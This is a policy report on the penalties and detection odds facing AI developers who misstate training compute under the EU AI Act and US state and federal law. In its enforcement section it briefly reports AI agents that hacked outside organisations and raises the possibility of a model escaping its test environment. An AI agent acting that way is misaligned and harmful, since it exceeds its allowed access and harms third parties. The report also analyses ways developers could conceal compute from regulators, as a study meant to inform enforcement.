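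Even so, this access covers only part of a compute calculation. The weights reveal the number of parameters but do not directly reveal the number of training tokens. The developer in the earlier example, with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, could report the correct parameter count but claim only 14 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.2 × 10^25. The hosting infrastructure may not help either, because a company can train a model on one cluster and run it for customers on another. The Commission would probably have to request the training logs and chip records under Article 91.

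The implementing regulation requires a provider's written defence to be correct, complete and not misleading. But the ground for fining rule-breaking refers to the AI Act itself, so a fine for lying in the defence would again depend on the broad reading of the ground for incorrect information. The Commission can, however, reopen a case that it closed because of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, such as a false compute figure.

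The Commission can also order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. Such an order requires an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A wrong compute figure would not meet this test on its own, but it might if it had kept the Commission from learning about a model with dangerous capabilities.

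### The time limit

The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as a request for information, a request for model access or the opening of proceedings, restarts the five years. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time while the Commission's decision is before the Court of Justice.

If a developer sends the Commission a false answer on 1 March 2027, the Commission can normally fine the developer until 1 March 2032. If the Commission sends a request about the figure on 1 February 2031, the deadline moves to 1 February 2036. Another request in 2035 could extend the deadline only to 1 March 2037, ten years after the false answer.

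For continuing conduct, the limitation period starts when the conduct stops. A developer that never notifies the Commission of a model probably continues the breach until it does, and one that keeps a false total in its documentation may continue it for as long as the total stays there. A developer that gives a false answer completes the breach on the day it sends the answer. Staying silent could therefore remain punishable for much longer than answering falsely, which partly offsets the lower risk of ignoring a first request. The limitation period also affects the chance of detection, since evidence that surfaces after it expires can't lead to a fine.

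Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it, and steps to enforce payment restart that period too.

### Taking the model off the market

For some developers, losing access to the EU market would be worse than a fine. In September 2026 the Commission said it could have models restricted, withdrawn or recalled in extreme cases, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relayed a report by the German technology site Heise. Article 93 gives the Commission this power and also lets it ask for corrective measures. A provider can offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding. If the provider breaks them, the Commission can reopen the case.

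A developer with €10 billion in annual sales, a fifth of them in the EU, would lose about €167 million in revenue a month if it had to withdraw all its models there. After two months, the loss would exceed the maximum fine of €300 million. Lost revenue overstates lost profit, because the developer would also save the cost of running the models. But the loss could continue after the models return if customers don't come back.

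A court would probably consider withdrawal disproportionate for a model that slightly exceeded 10^25 FLOP and proved safe. The Commission would have a stronger case if the developer had skipped the safety evaluations and refused to carry them out after being caught. Withdrawal is therefore a weaker threat to developers of the many models just above the threshold than to developers that hid something dangerous.

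### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines only from 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It described informal compliance talks with providers as its "first tool of choice" and intended to continue them.

Formal requests followed within weeks, although sources disagree on the day. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first ones to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The later date can't be right, because on 26 August Euractiv reported that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week, and Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies had received requests. The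 earlier date was a Monday, which fits Euractiv's account, and Mätzler is a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose models, so he is well placed to know when the letters arrived.

The AI Office asked some developers of the most advanced models about model security, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release. It asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules and the duty to summarise their training data. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv that some providers received no questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

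None of the published accounts mentions a question about training compute. The closest is Mätzler's remark that the AI Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk, which is hard to do without estimating training compute. The full text of the requests is not public, so some may have asked for a figure.

In October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Relying on that report, Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) adds that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents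 there had been and how they had changed their safety practices (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

These cases have raised the question of whether the Act applies to a model before its release. This matters for compute because a provider's duty to notify can begin before the main training run ends. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply before release because it exempts research and testing. A Commission official replied, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing unless a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. If the lawyers are right, a developer might argue that it owed no notice until release and that an earlier false figure broke no rule. This defence would not help a developer that stayed silent after putting the model on sale.

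As of early December 2026, no fine under Article 101 had been publicly reported. According to Uuk, three AI policy organisations, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, said in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as compute use.

### What fines in merger cases suggest

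The Commission has more experience with false statements by companies that want to merge. The Merger Regulation lets it fine a company up to 1% of its turnover for each piece of incorrect or misleading information. The shares in the table are estimates based on the companies' published revenues.

| Company and fine | False or misleading information | How it surfaced | Fine as a share of the ceiling |
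|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2017: €110 million | Facebook could not reliably match its users' accounts with WhatsApp accounts automatically | WhatsApp announced in 2016 that it might link users' phone numbers to Facebook accounts | About 22% |
| General Electric, 2019: €52 million | General Electric was developing no offshore wind turbine more powerful than its existing 6-megawatt model | Information from a third party showed that it was offering customers a 12-megawatt turbine | About 5% |
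| Sigma-Aldrich, 2021: €7.5 million | Sigma-Aldrich concealed a research project linked to a business it had to sell | The project came to light after the Commission had approved the merger | Roughly 12% |

Facebook had about €25 billion in revenue in 2016, so the maximum fine for each infringement was about €250 million. The Commission found two infringements, one in the notification and one in a reply to a request for information. General Electric's maximum fine was about €1 billion for a single infringement. The figure for Sigma-Aldrich is the least certain because it assumes three infringements and uses the company's sales in 2014, its last full year before the German company Merck bought it. The share would be far smaller if measured against Merck's sales.

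Facebook's case is the most similar to a false compute report because the company misstated a technical fact that the Commission couldn't easily observe. The Commission found that automatic matching had already been possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known it. It fined the company even though the false statement had not changed its decision to approve the merger. Article 101 doesn't require harm either, so a developer could be fined for hiding a model that turned out to be safe.

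The false statements in the Facebook and General Electric cases came to light because the company had to tell its customers or users about the product it had denied. A developer rarely has to tell customers how much compute it used, so a false compute figure may stay hidden for longer. It is also harder to prove false than a denial that a turbine is on offer, because the developer can defend a low total with assumptions about utilisation or by classifying part of the training as research.

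For a developer with €10 billion in turnover, the ceiling in Article 101 is €300 million. If the Commission fined the developer between 5% and 22% of that ceiling for a false compute figure, the fine would be between €15 million and €66 million. Three cases are too few to predict a fine, but they suggest that a developer should not expect the maximum for a single false statement.

The fines also came slowly. Facebook paid almost three years after its false statements and General Electric a little over two, while the Sigma-Aldrich case took about six. Under the AI Act's five-year limit, a case as slow as Sigma-Aldrich would succeed only if the Commission had taken an investigative step in time to restart the limitation period.

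## What can American law do to a developer, or its staff, over a false compute figure?

American law punishes lies to federal agencies severely, but no federal rule currently requires developers to report training compute. The duties that depend on compute are in state laws. These laws let attorneys general seek up to $1 million or $3 million per violation from large developers, but set no penalties for the employees who chose the figure. Those employees can still go to prison, though usually only if the false figure reaches a federal agency, a state filing office or investors.

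### The federal reporting rule that lapsed

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The reports had to cover the company's training plans, its protection of the model weights and the results of its safety tests.

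In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent version. Every quarter, a developer would have had to report any run above 10^26 operations that it had carried out or planned for the next six months, and answer the bureau's questions within 30 days. A developer that had reported once would also have had to confirm in later quarters if it had nothing new to declare, so it would have had to sign a false statement to hide its next model. The bureau expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies.

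The government required these reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Anyone who wilfully withholds the information faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. General federal sentencing law can raise the maximum fine for a company to $200,000 or to twice its gain from the offence, whichever is greater. But by the deterrence condition, F ≥ G / p, a fine of twice the gain deters only if the chance of punishment is at least 50%. The prison term, which applied to people rather than companies, was probably the more serious threat.

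President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the bureau never finalised its proposal. A later president could demand compute reports again under the same Act, as long as Congress keeps renewing the power.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no federal duty to report training compute. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July, he said Congress and the president had so far been unwilling to pass similar legislation, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). In late November, Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) still described federal AI legislation as a promise of the new majorities in Congress.

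### Civil penalties in three states

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 (the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) have nearly identical penalty clauses. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms the Illinois maximums. The Illinois daily penalty comes from an earlier version of the bill published by the Illinois General Assembly.

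| State | Maximum civil penalty | Daily penalty | Who enforces | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | None | Attorney general | Since January 2026 |
| New York | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1,000 for a missing or false disclosure statement | Attorney general; the Department of Financial Services imposes the daily penalty | From 1 January 2027 |
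| Illinois | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1,000 for a missing or false disclosure statement | Attorney general; the state's emergency management agency imposes the daily penalty | From 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

Legislators in California and New York had considered much larger penalties. Amendments to SB 53 lowered its maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Morrison Foerster reports that New York's original Act allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

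California and New York ban developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, and ban large developers from making false statements about whether they comply with their own safety frameworks, the documents that describe how they handle such risks. Illinois has copied these bans. In all three states, the attorney general can seek penalties when a large developer makes one of these false statements, fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report a safety incident or breaks its own framework.

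The penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up with $300 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report, but it faces no penalty under these clauses if it doesn't, even if investors value it at billions of dollars. The clauses therefore don't cover the smaller developers that are probably the most tempted to hide a model.

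An attorney general could still use more general laws against such a company. The Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) notes that attorneys general have generally relied on consumer protection law in lawsuits over harmful chatbots and intrusions by AI agents. California's Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 for each unlawful business practice, which can include a breach of another statute. The penalty for one missing report would be tiny. The total could become large if a court counted every misled customer separately, but few customers choose an AI model by its training compute.

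### Do the state laws catch a false claim to be below the threshold?

Suppose a developer with billions in revenue trains its first frontier model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and announces that it used 9 × 10^25. Its legal status depends on the true total, so it is still a large frontier developer. It has therefore failed to publish documents that the states require, and each state's attorney general can sue over those omissions without having to show that the announcement was itself illegal.

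In 2027, the maximum penalties might add up as follows:

- California: $2 million, for a missing transparency report and a missing safety framework.
- New York: $4 million for the same two documents, if a court treats the second as a later violation, plus $365,000 for a year without a disclosure statement.
- Illinois: $1 million for the missing transparency report, plus $365,000 for the disclosure statement. The duty to have a framework starts in 2028.

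That comes to about $7.7 million. The total is uncertain because the laws don't explain how to count violations and penalties must reflect severity. It would be lower for a developer that had already declared an earlier frontier model, because its framework and disclosure statement would already be in place. Hiding a second model might then leave only the transparency report missing, with a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation in each state. Skipping safety assessments that the framework promised would be another violation.

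The ban on false statements adds less than it seems to, because a bare claim to have used 9 × 10^25 operations doesn't mention catastrophic risk. An attorney general could argue that the claim implies something about risk, because legislators chose the threshold to identify potentially dangerous models. But the ban applies only to frontier developers, so the attorney general would first have to prove that the true total exceeded 10^26 operations. With that proof, a case over the missing documents would be easier to win than one over the false statement.

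A compute figure is more clearly covered if the developer's framework depends on it. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy, for example, used a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) as one trigger for new safety assessments. If a large developer made such a promise in its framework, then used five times as much compute as before but reported only three times as much, it would make a false statement about its compliance. It would also break the framework by skipping the assessment.

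The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith applies only to the ban on false statements, not to missing documents. A developer therefore has no express defence if it honestly estimates 9.5 × 10^25, publishes nothing and turns out to have used 1.05 × 10^26. Its honesty should still reduce the severity of the violation, and an attorney general may decide not to sue. The National Law Review advises developers to write a memorandum recording the computing assumptions behind their classification. This would be useful evidence for an honest developer, but if a dishonest developer recorded the real total, that record would help prove that the false figure was deliberate.

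New York's disclosure statement could eventually make false compute figures easier to punish. If the department used its power to require training compute in the statement, a large developer that reported a false total would owe $1,000 a day until it corrected the figure. The attorney general could also seek up to $1 million more because the document did not comply with the Act. The daily penalty is weak on its own, since it would take more than two and a half years to reach $1 million.

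The clause behind the daily penalty is also badly drafted. As published by the New York State Legislature, it applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without a current statement, but the Act defines only "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". A court would probably read the phrase to mean a frontier model that belongs to a large frontier developer. When New York opened its registration portal, a state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would enforce the law against companies that fail to register, The Paypers reported.

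Attorneys general also need time and staff. New York's attorney general announced an AI unit on 17 November 2026 and was still hiring lawyers for it later that month, according to The Legal 500. California's law sets no time limit for a penalty case, so the state's general one-year limit for civil penalties may apply. In that case, if the year starts when a developer fails to publish a report, the attorney general would have only that year to discover a false claim and sue. A court might instead treat the failure as continuing until the developer publishes.

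SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the law's definitions. The department must consider how well outsiders can verify which developers are covered, according to the text published by the California Legislature. It could recommend replacing or supplementing the compute threshold with something easier to observe, but only new legislation could make the change.

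### When a false figure is a federal crime

Section 1001 of title 18 of the United States Code is the main federal law against lying to the government. It applies even if the lie wasn't told under oath. A violation carries up to five years in prison in ordinary cases. The maximum fine is $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for a company, or twice the gain or loss if that is greater. Prosecutors must prove four things beyond reasonable doubt.

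**The statement was false.** A reported total of 9 × 10^25 operations is false if the developer used 1.5 × 10^26 and the question clearly covers all of them. Falsity is harder to prove if the developer left out a run it called research and the rules don't say clearly whether such runs count. Even an uncertain estimate can be false if the person giving it doesn't believe it. Section 1001 also covers concealing a fact by a trick or scheme, but courts generally require a legal duty to disclose it. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., overturned an official's concealment convictions in *United States v. Safavian* (2008) because he had no such duty.

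**The falsehood was material.** Under the Supreme Court's test in *Kungys v. United States* (1988), a false statement is material if it has a natural tendency to influence the agency's decision or is capable of influencing it, even if it did not change the decision. A false total below a reporting threshold would easily qualify. Reporting 2.1 × 10^26 instead of 2.2 × 10^26 probably would not, unless the agency relied on the exact figure.

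**The person lied knowingly and wilfully.** The speaker must have known that the statement was false and, under the Justice Department's current reading of "wilfully", that making it was unlawful. Honest mistakes and ordinary carelessness are therefore not crimes under this section. In the earlier example, the employee who forgot to count the discarded synthetic data would not be guilty, but the managers who relabelled training as research could be. Courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so someone who strongly suspects that a total is wrong and deliberately avoids checking it may also count as knowing that it was false.

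**The matter was within federal jurisdiction.** The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Rodgers* (1984) that a matter is within an agency's jurisdiction if the agency has the power to act on it, even if it can't make binding decisions about it. In *United States v. Yermian* (1984), the Court held that prosecutors don't have to prove that the speaker knew a federal agency was involved.

These requirements lead to different results depending on where the figure goes.

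If the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal had become law, a false quarterly report would have been a clear case, because the report would have gone to a federal agency under a federal rule and the false figure would have determined whether the agency asked further questions. A developer that filed nothing would have broken the duty to report, which is an offence under the Defense Production Act if done wilfully. It might also have committed concealment under section 1001 if it used a scheme to hide the run, such as splitting the run's records between two subsidiaries.

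A false statement to the federal government can be a crime even when it is made voluntarily. Suppose the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models by agreement with their developers, is examining a new model. An official asks whether training exceeded 10^26 operations, and one of the developer's employees answers "no", knowing that it did. The Supreme Court held in *Brogan v. United States* (1998) that a simple false denial is enough. Prosecutors would still have to show that the answer could have influenced something the centre does, such as how thoroughly it tests the model. The employee could lawfully have declined to answer, because reporting the figure was voluntary.

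A figure that goes only to a state is normally outside section 1001, though there are exceptions when a state agency helps carry out a federal programme. In *United States v. Wright* (1993), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a water plant operator who had sent false measurements to a local office in Oklahoma, because the federal Environmental Protection Agency retained authority over drinking water there. No federal agency has a comparable role under the state AI laws. California may pass incident reports on to the federal government, but that probably doesn't bring a compute figure in them under section 1001 if no federal agency has the power to act on it.

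The state laws do provide one possible route to federal jurisdiction. Each lets officials designate an equivalent federal standard for reporting safety incidents, which a developer can then follow instead of the state rule. If that standard required reports to a federal agency, a false training compute figure in one of those reports could fall under section 1001.

### State crimes and securities fraud

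New York makes it a crime to give a public office a document for its records knowing that the document contains false information. The offence is a misdemeanour, or a felony with a maximum of four years in prison if the person also intends to defraud the state. It applies to individuals as well as companies, so an employee who entered a false compute total in a New York disclosure statement could face prosecution. But no statute yet requires the statement to include a compute total, and a developer that denies having crossed the threshold wouldn't file a statement at all.

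California also punishes people who knowingly file false instruments with public offices, though courts don't treat every document as an "instrument". Neither offence covers a false claim on a developer's website, because nobody has filed it with a public office. Transparency reports are the most visible documents under these laws, but they are among the hardest to prosecute as false filings because developers publish them on their own websites.

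California once considered a stronger rule. An early version of SB 1047 would have required some developers to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that they complied with the law. The California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says the chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign. Legislators later dropped the perjury provision, and the governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. None of the three state laws in the table requires an executive to certify a compute total, though the Illinois law requires the outside auditor to sign the annual compliance audit.

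Federal fraud law can apply when a false figure reaches investors. Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted under the Securities Exchange Act, prohibits materially false statements in connection with the purchase or sale of securities, including shares in private companies. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison for an individual and a fine of up to $25 million for a company.

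The main difficulty is that a fact is material here only if a reasonable investor would be likely to consider it important. A possible $1 million penalty is trivial to a company worth $100 billion. A false compute figure matters more if it hides a risk that the EU will fine the developer 3% of its turnover or take its model off the market. Suppose the developer sells shares with a statement that none of its models exceeds the EU's threshold, while its managers know that its best-selling model does. Investors could reasonably consider the false statement important. The case would be much weaker if the developer had said nothing about the threshold, because the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that pure silence does not violate the part of the rule that covers misleading statements.

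Developers also have an incentive to give investors and regulators different figures. A large training run suggests a capable model, which attracts investors, but it may also bring legal duties. If a developer claims 1.5 × 10^26 operations in a sales presentation and reports 9 × 10^25 to a regulator for the same training run, the two statements are evidence that at least one figure is wrong.

Wire fraud, another common charge, is a poor substitute when no investors or customers were deceived, because it requires a scheme to obtain money or property. In *Cleveland v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a state licence isn't property in the state's hands, even if the applicant lied to get it. A developer that lies only to avoid a reporting duty takes even less from the state than someone who obtains a licence.

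### Why it matters who pays

So far, this report has treated the developer as a single decision-maker that gains from a false figure and is penalized if caught. In practice, an engineer may add up the training logs, a lawyer may decide which runs count, and an executive may approve the total. If the company is fined four years later, the shareholders pay, and the person who chose the figure may already have left with a bonus.

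Suppose a head of training expects to earn an extra $2 million if a model ships without additional safety duties, and thinks a false figure has a 20% chance of being detected. The deterrence condition applies to her too, so she must stand to lose at least $2 million / 0.2 = $10 million if caught. If the company can only punish her by firing her, and losing her job would cost her $3 million, she will lie even if the company would much rather she didn't. Raising the company's fine gives it more reason to stop her, but doesn't let it punish her more severely.

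Polinsky and Shavell's *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment Given the Existence of Corporate Liability?* (1993) models a company that pays for the harm its employees cause. The company has good reason to discipline them, but it can't take more from them than they have to lose. When that isn't enough to make employees careful, the state can help by punishing them directly. Prison is particularly useful because it can deter people who couldn't pay a large enough fine. If the head of training regards a year in prison as equivalent to losing $3.5 million, a two-year sentence makes up for a $7 million shortfall in what she can pay. Prison would also deter her even if her employer could reimburse a fine.

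This argument works best when the employee wants to lie and the company doesn't. With compute figures, senior managers may want the lie because it saves the company the cost of the duties. Personal liability can still help, since the managers then need someone willing to take the risk. An employee who faces a 20% chance of a punishment equivalent to losing $10 million should demand at least $2 million to sign a false figure, which raises the company's cost of lying. Prosecutors may also get her to testify against her managers in return for a lighter sentence.

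Employees who refuse to falsify a figure also need protection from their employers. SB 53 bans retaliation against staff who report violations to the attorney general, but only if they are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the training logs may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that New York's Act doesn't address whistleblowers, although other laws may protect employees there.

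Estimating training compute involves judgement, and an engineer who fears prison for a reasonable choice about which runs to count may refuse to do the job or report everything as training. Section 1001 reduces this danger by requiring proof that the person lied knowingly and wilfully, but that also makes guilty people harder to convict. In a large company, one employee may know the total in the logs while another writes the report, and prosecutors have to prove what a particular person knew.

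### How fines on companies can discourage internal checks

Companies can catch a false figure before it is filed more easily than regulators can, because they have the logs. Jennifer Arlen (1994) showed in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* that heavier corporate fines can discourage companies from checking, though they can also encourage it.

Internal checks have two effects on a company that must pay for its employees' crimes. They reduce the number of crimes, because employees are more likely to be caught, but they also increase the chance that the government learns about the crimes that still happen. Suppose that the company gains nothing from a false report and faces a $100 million fine for each one that the government proves:

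| | Share of reports that employees falsify | Chance that the government proves a false one | Expected fine per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No internal checks | 10% | 10% | $1 million |
| Internal checks | 6% | 30% | $1.8 million |

The checks prevent 40% of the false reports but raise the company's expected fines by $800,000 per report, on top of anything the checks themselves cost. Doubling the fine to $200 million raises the difference to $1.6 million, giving the company even more reason not to check. One remedy is to set lower fines for companies with good internal checks. In this example, lowering their fine to $55 million while keeping it at $100 million for everyone else would bring their expected fine just below $1 million.

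Arlen's result is theoretical and depends on how much the checks help the government. The effect could be strong for compute because most of the evidence is inside the company. An internal review that finds a total of 1.5 × 10^26 creates a document proving that the company knew it. A company that never adds up its compute can more easily claim an honest mistake, unless prosecutors can prove deliberate ignorance. But a review before the company files anything can prevent the offence altogether, so companies have much less to fear from early checks than from late ones. The effect is also small in absolute terms with state penalties of $1 million to $3 million. It matters more for securities fraud or for fines on the scale of the EU's.

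### Prison for false emissions data

Volkswagen's diesel fraud led to prison sentences for employees who helped deceive regulators about technical data. The company sold nearly 600,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, the cars emitted far more than the law allowed.

James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer, helped develop the software and knew the company was using it to obtain false certifications. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy, and in August 2017 a federal judge in Detroit sentenced him to 40 months in prison and a $200,000 fine. Oliver Schmidt, who had run the company's environmental and engineering office in Michigan, helped mislead officials when they began asking about the emissions in 2015. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy and to violating the Clean Air Act, and in December 2017 he received seven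 years in prison and a $400,000 fine. Volkswagen also pleaded guilty and paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

The Volkswagen case resembles a false compute report because regulators relied on technical information that the company controlled, and staff chose what to tell them. But Volkswagen lied under a federal law with its own criminal penalties, and its cars polluted the air for years. Staff who hid a training run from California alone would not be deceiving a federal agency, so prosecutors could not bring the same charges. Prosecutors would also have less harm to show if the model turned out to be safe.

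The prosecutions also depended on whom the authorities could arrest. Liang lived in California, and Schmidt was arrested in Florida at the end of a holiday. American prosecutors also charged several managers senior to them who stayed in Germany, which generally doesn't extradite its citizens to the United States. Staff at American AI developers would find it harder to avoid arrest, but a foreign developer could have its compute figures prepared and approved in a country that won't extradite the people responsible.

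## How likely is a false compute figure to be detected?

The chance that a false report ends in a penalty, p, is the product of three smaller chances:

p = chance of a check × audit power × chance that the authority proves and punishes what it finds

Audit power is the chance that a check exposes a false report. Suppose an authority checks 40% of models, exposes half of the false reports it checks, and proves and punishes half of those. Then p, the overall chance that a false report is punished, is 10%. By the deterrence condition, deterring a false report worth €10 million to the developer requires a fine of €100 million. p also can't exceed any one of the three rates. If audit power is 13%, p is at most 13% even if the authority checks every model and wins every case.

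The chance that a model is checked depends on how many models there are. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and that between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. If the AI Office could closely examine 20 models a year, any one of 165 would have about a 12% chance of being examined that year. The chance would be lower for a model falsely reported as below the 10^25 threshold, because the AI Office would have to find it among the many models that really are below it. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models, notes that models trained with less compute are less likely to be publicly documented.

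The AI Office could instead write to every known provider and ask for its compute figure. That would bring the chance of a check close to 100%, but a letter has low audit power because a liar can repeat the lie. The chance of proof also depends on the kind of check. The EU requires proof that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. A rough estimate from outside the company may justify questions, but it would rarely be enough to prove this.

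### How much an outside estimate can expose

An authority that compares a reported figure with an outside estimate is running a statistical test. It must decide how far the estimate may exceed the report before it treats the report as suspicious. A lower limit catches more false reports but also produces more false alarms.

Suppose the estimate of a developer's compute is typically off by a factor of two. Such errors multiply, so they are easier to handle as logarithms, where a factor of two corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.3 in log10. If the log errors are normally distributed, the estimate will exceed 3.1 times the true compute for 5% of honest developers. An authority that wants to hold false alarms to 5% must therefore ignore every estimate below 3.1 times the reported figure.

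A developer that reports half its compute starts with an estimate centred on twice the reported figure. The estimate then has to be only 1.55 times too high to pass the limit, which happens 26% of the time. For an understatement factor k and a standard deviation σ, the general formula is

audit power = Φ(log10(k) / σ − 1.645)

where Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the given value, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% above it.

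The assumed error is close to the smallest that outsiders claim. Epoch AI's *Estimation* sorts its figures into three grades, each with a 90% interval: a factor of 3 either way for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". A 90% interval leaves 5% of errors above it, so setting the limit at its upper end holds false alarms to 5%.

| Quality of the estimate | Limit, as a multiple of the reported figure | Power if understated by 30% | Twofold | Fivefold | Tenfold |
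|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typically off by a factor of two | 3.1 | 13% | 26% | 75% | 95% |
| Epoch AI, Confident | 3 | 13% | 27% | 78% | 96% |
| Epoch AI, Likely | 10 | 8% | 13% | 31% | 50% |
| Epoch AI, Speculative | 31 | 7% | 9% | 19% | 29% |

A developer that understates its compute by 30% reports 70% of the true total, so the true total is 1.43 times the reported figure. With a Speculative estimate, the authority flags 7% of developers that understate by this much and 5% of honest developers. If it fined everyone it flagged, lying would raise the chance of a fine by only two percentage points, and deterring a lie that gains the developer €10 million would require a fine of about €500 million.

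The developers most tempted to lie may also be the hardest to catch with this test. A developer whose model is just above the EU threshold needs to understate its compute only slightly to get below it, and even with a Confident estimate, the test would detect an understatement by a factor of 1.2 less than 9% of the time. The Commission's 30% margin for estimates weakens the test further. If the authority raises its limit by a factor of 1.3 to allow for the margin, the chance of detecting a twofold understatement falls from 26% to 15% in the first row of the table.

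An authority will rarely have a Confident estimate that it can use to detect a false figure. Epoch AI gives that grade when the developer has published the compute, model size and amount of data, or enough detail to calculate them without assumptions. A dishonest developer would falsify those details, so the estimate would match the false figure. When a developer publishes little, the estimate may be Speculative, like the one for OpenAI's GPT-4, which relied on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. The grades may somewhat overstate the error in compute, though, because each reflects the least certain of compute, model size and amount of data.

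Epoch AI also has a method that depends less on what the developer discloses. It compares a model's scores on many benchmarks (standard tests) with those of models whose compute is known, to estimate how much compute would normally produce such scores. But this would overestimate the compute used by a developer with unusually efficient training methods, so an honest company could trigger a false alarm.

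Even a perfect outside estimate would not expose some false reports, because outsiders and regulators count different things. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, Epoch AI counts only the final training run, which leaves out compute spent on private synthetic data. The careless developer in the earlier example spent a quarter of its compute on such data. An estimate of its final run alone would be centred on 9 × 10^24, close to the 9.3 × 10^24 it reported, so the false report would look correct.

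An authority can catch more understatements by tolerating more false alarms. If it accepts a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, it catches 56% of twofold understatements in the first row, up from 26%. This makes sense if the authority uses the flag only to decide whose records to request.

### What chip records add

Records of the chips used in training give a much more precise estimate of compute. Suppose an authority knows exactly how many chips a run used and for how long, but not their utilisation. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30% to 50%. If 90% of runs fall in that range, the estimate is within a factor of about 1.3 of the truth 90% of the time. With false alarms again at 5%, the authority would detect 74% of reports that understate compute by 30% and more than 99% of those that understate it by half.

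Suppose a developer has reported half its true compute. An authority that compares every report with an outside estimate of the Likely grade has a 13% chance of finding the understatement. If it proves half of what it finds, p is 100% × 13% × 50%, or about 6%. A second authority obtains chip records for only one developer in five, but those records give it a 99% chance of finding the understatement. If it proves 80% of what it finds, p is 20% × 99% × 80%, or about 16%.

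Many developers rent their chips, so a cloud company holds some of these records. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) found in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud companies already record hardware type and hours of use for billing, and that customers would find these data very difficult or impossible to alter. Few customers of any one cloud company can access enough chips to train a frontier model, so an authority would have to examine only a few accounts.

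Billing records give only an upper limit on the compute of any single run, because a customer can use the same chips for one large training run, several small ones or serving a finished model to users. A developer whose billing records show 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP can still claim that a third of it was exploratory research. Heim and colleagues suggest identifying the type of work from patterns in chip use, power draw and network traffic. In one set of tests, software distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy, but researchers had run most of the jobs themselves on a limited range of hardware. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer. A run that a customer was trying to disguise would also be harder to classify than one in a laboratory test.

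A developer can also divide a run among several cloud companies so that none sees the total. Heim and colleagues suggest that each company record both the speed and the amount of computation, since a cluster fast enough for a frontier run is noticeable even if it does only part of the work. Billing records are less useful when the developer owns its data centres or belongs to the same group as the cloud company, because the firm holding the records then has a stake in the reported figure.

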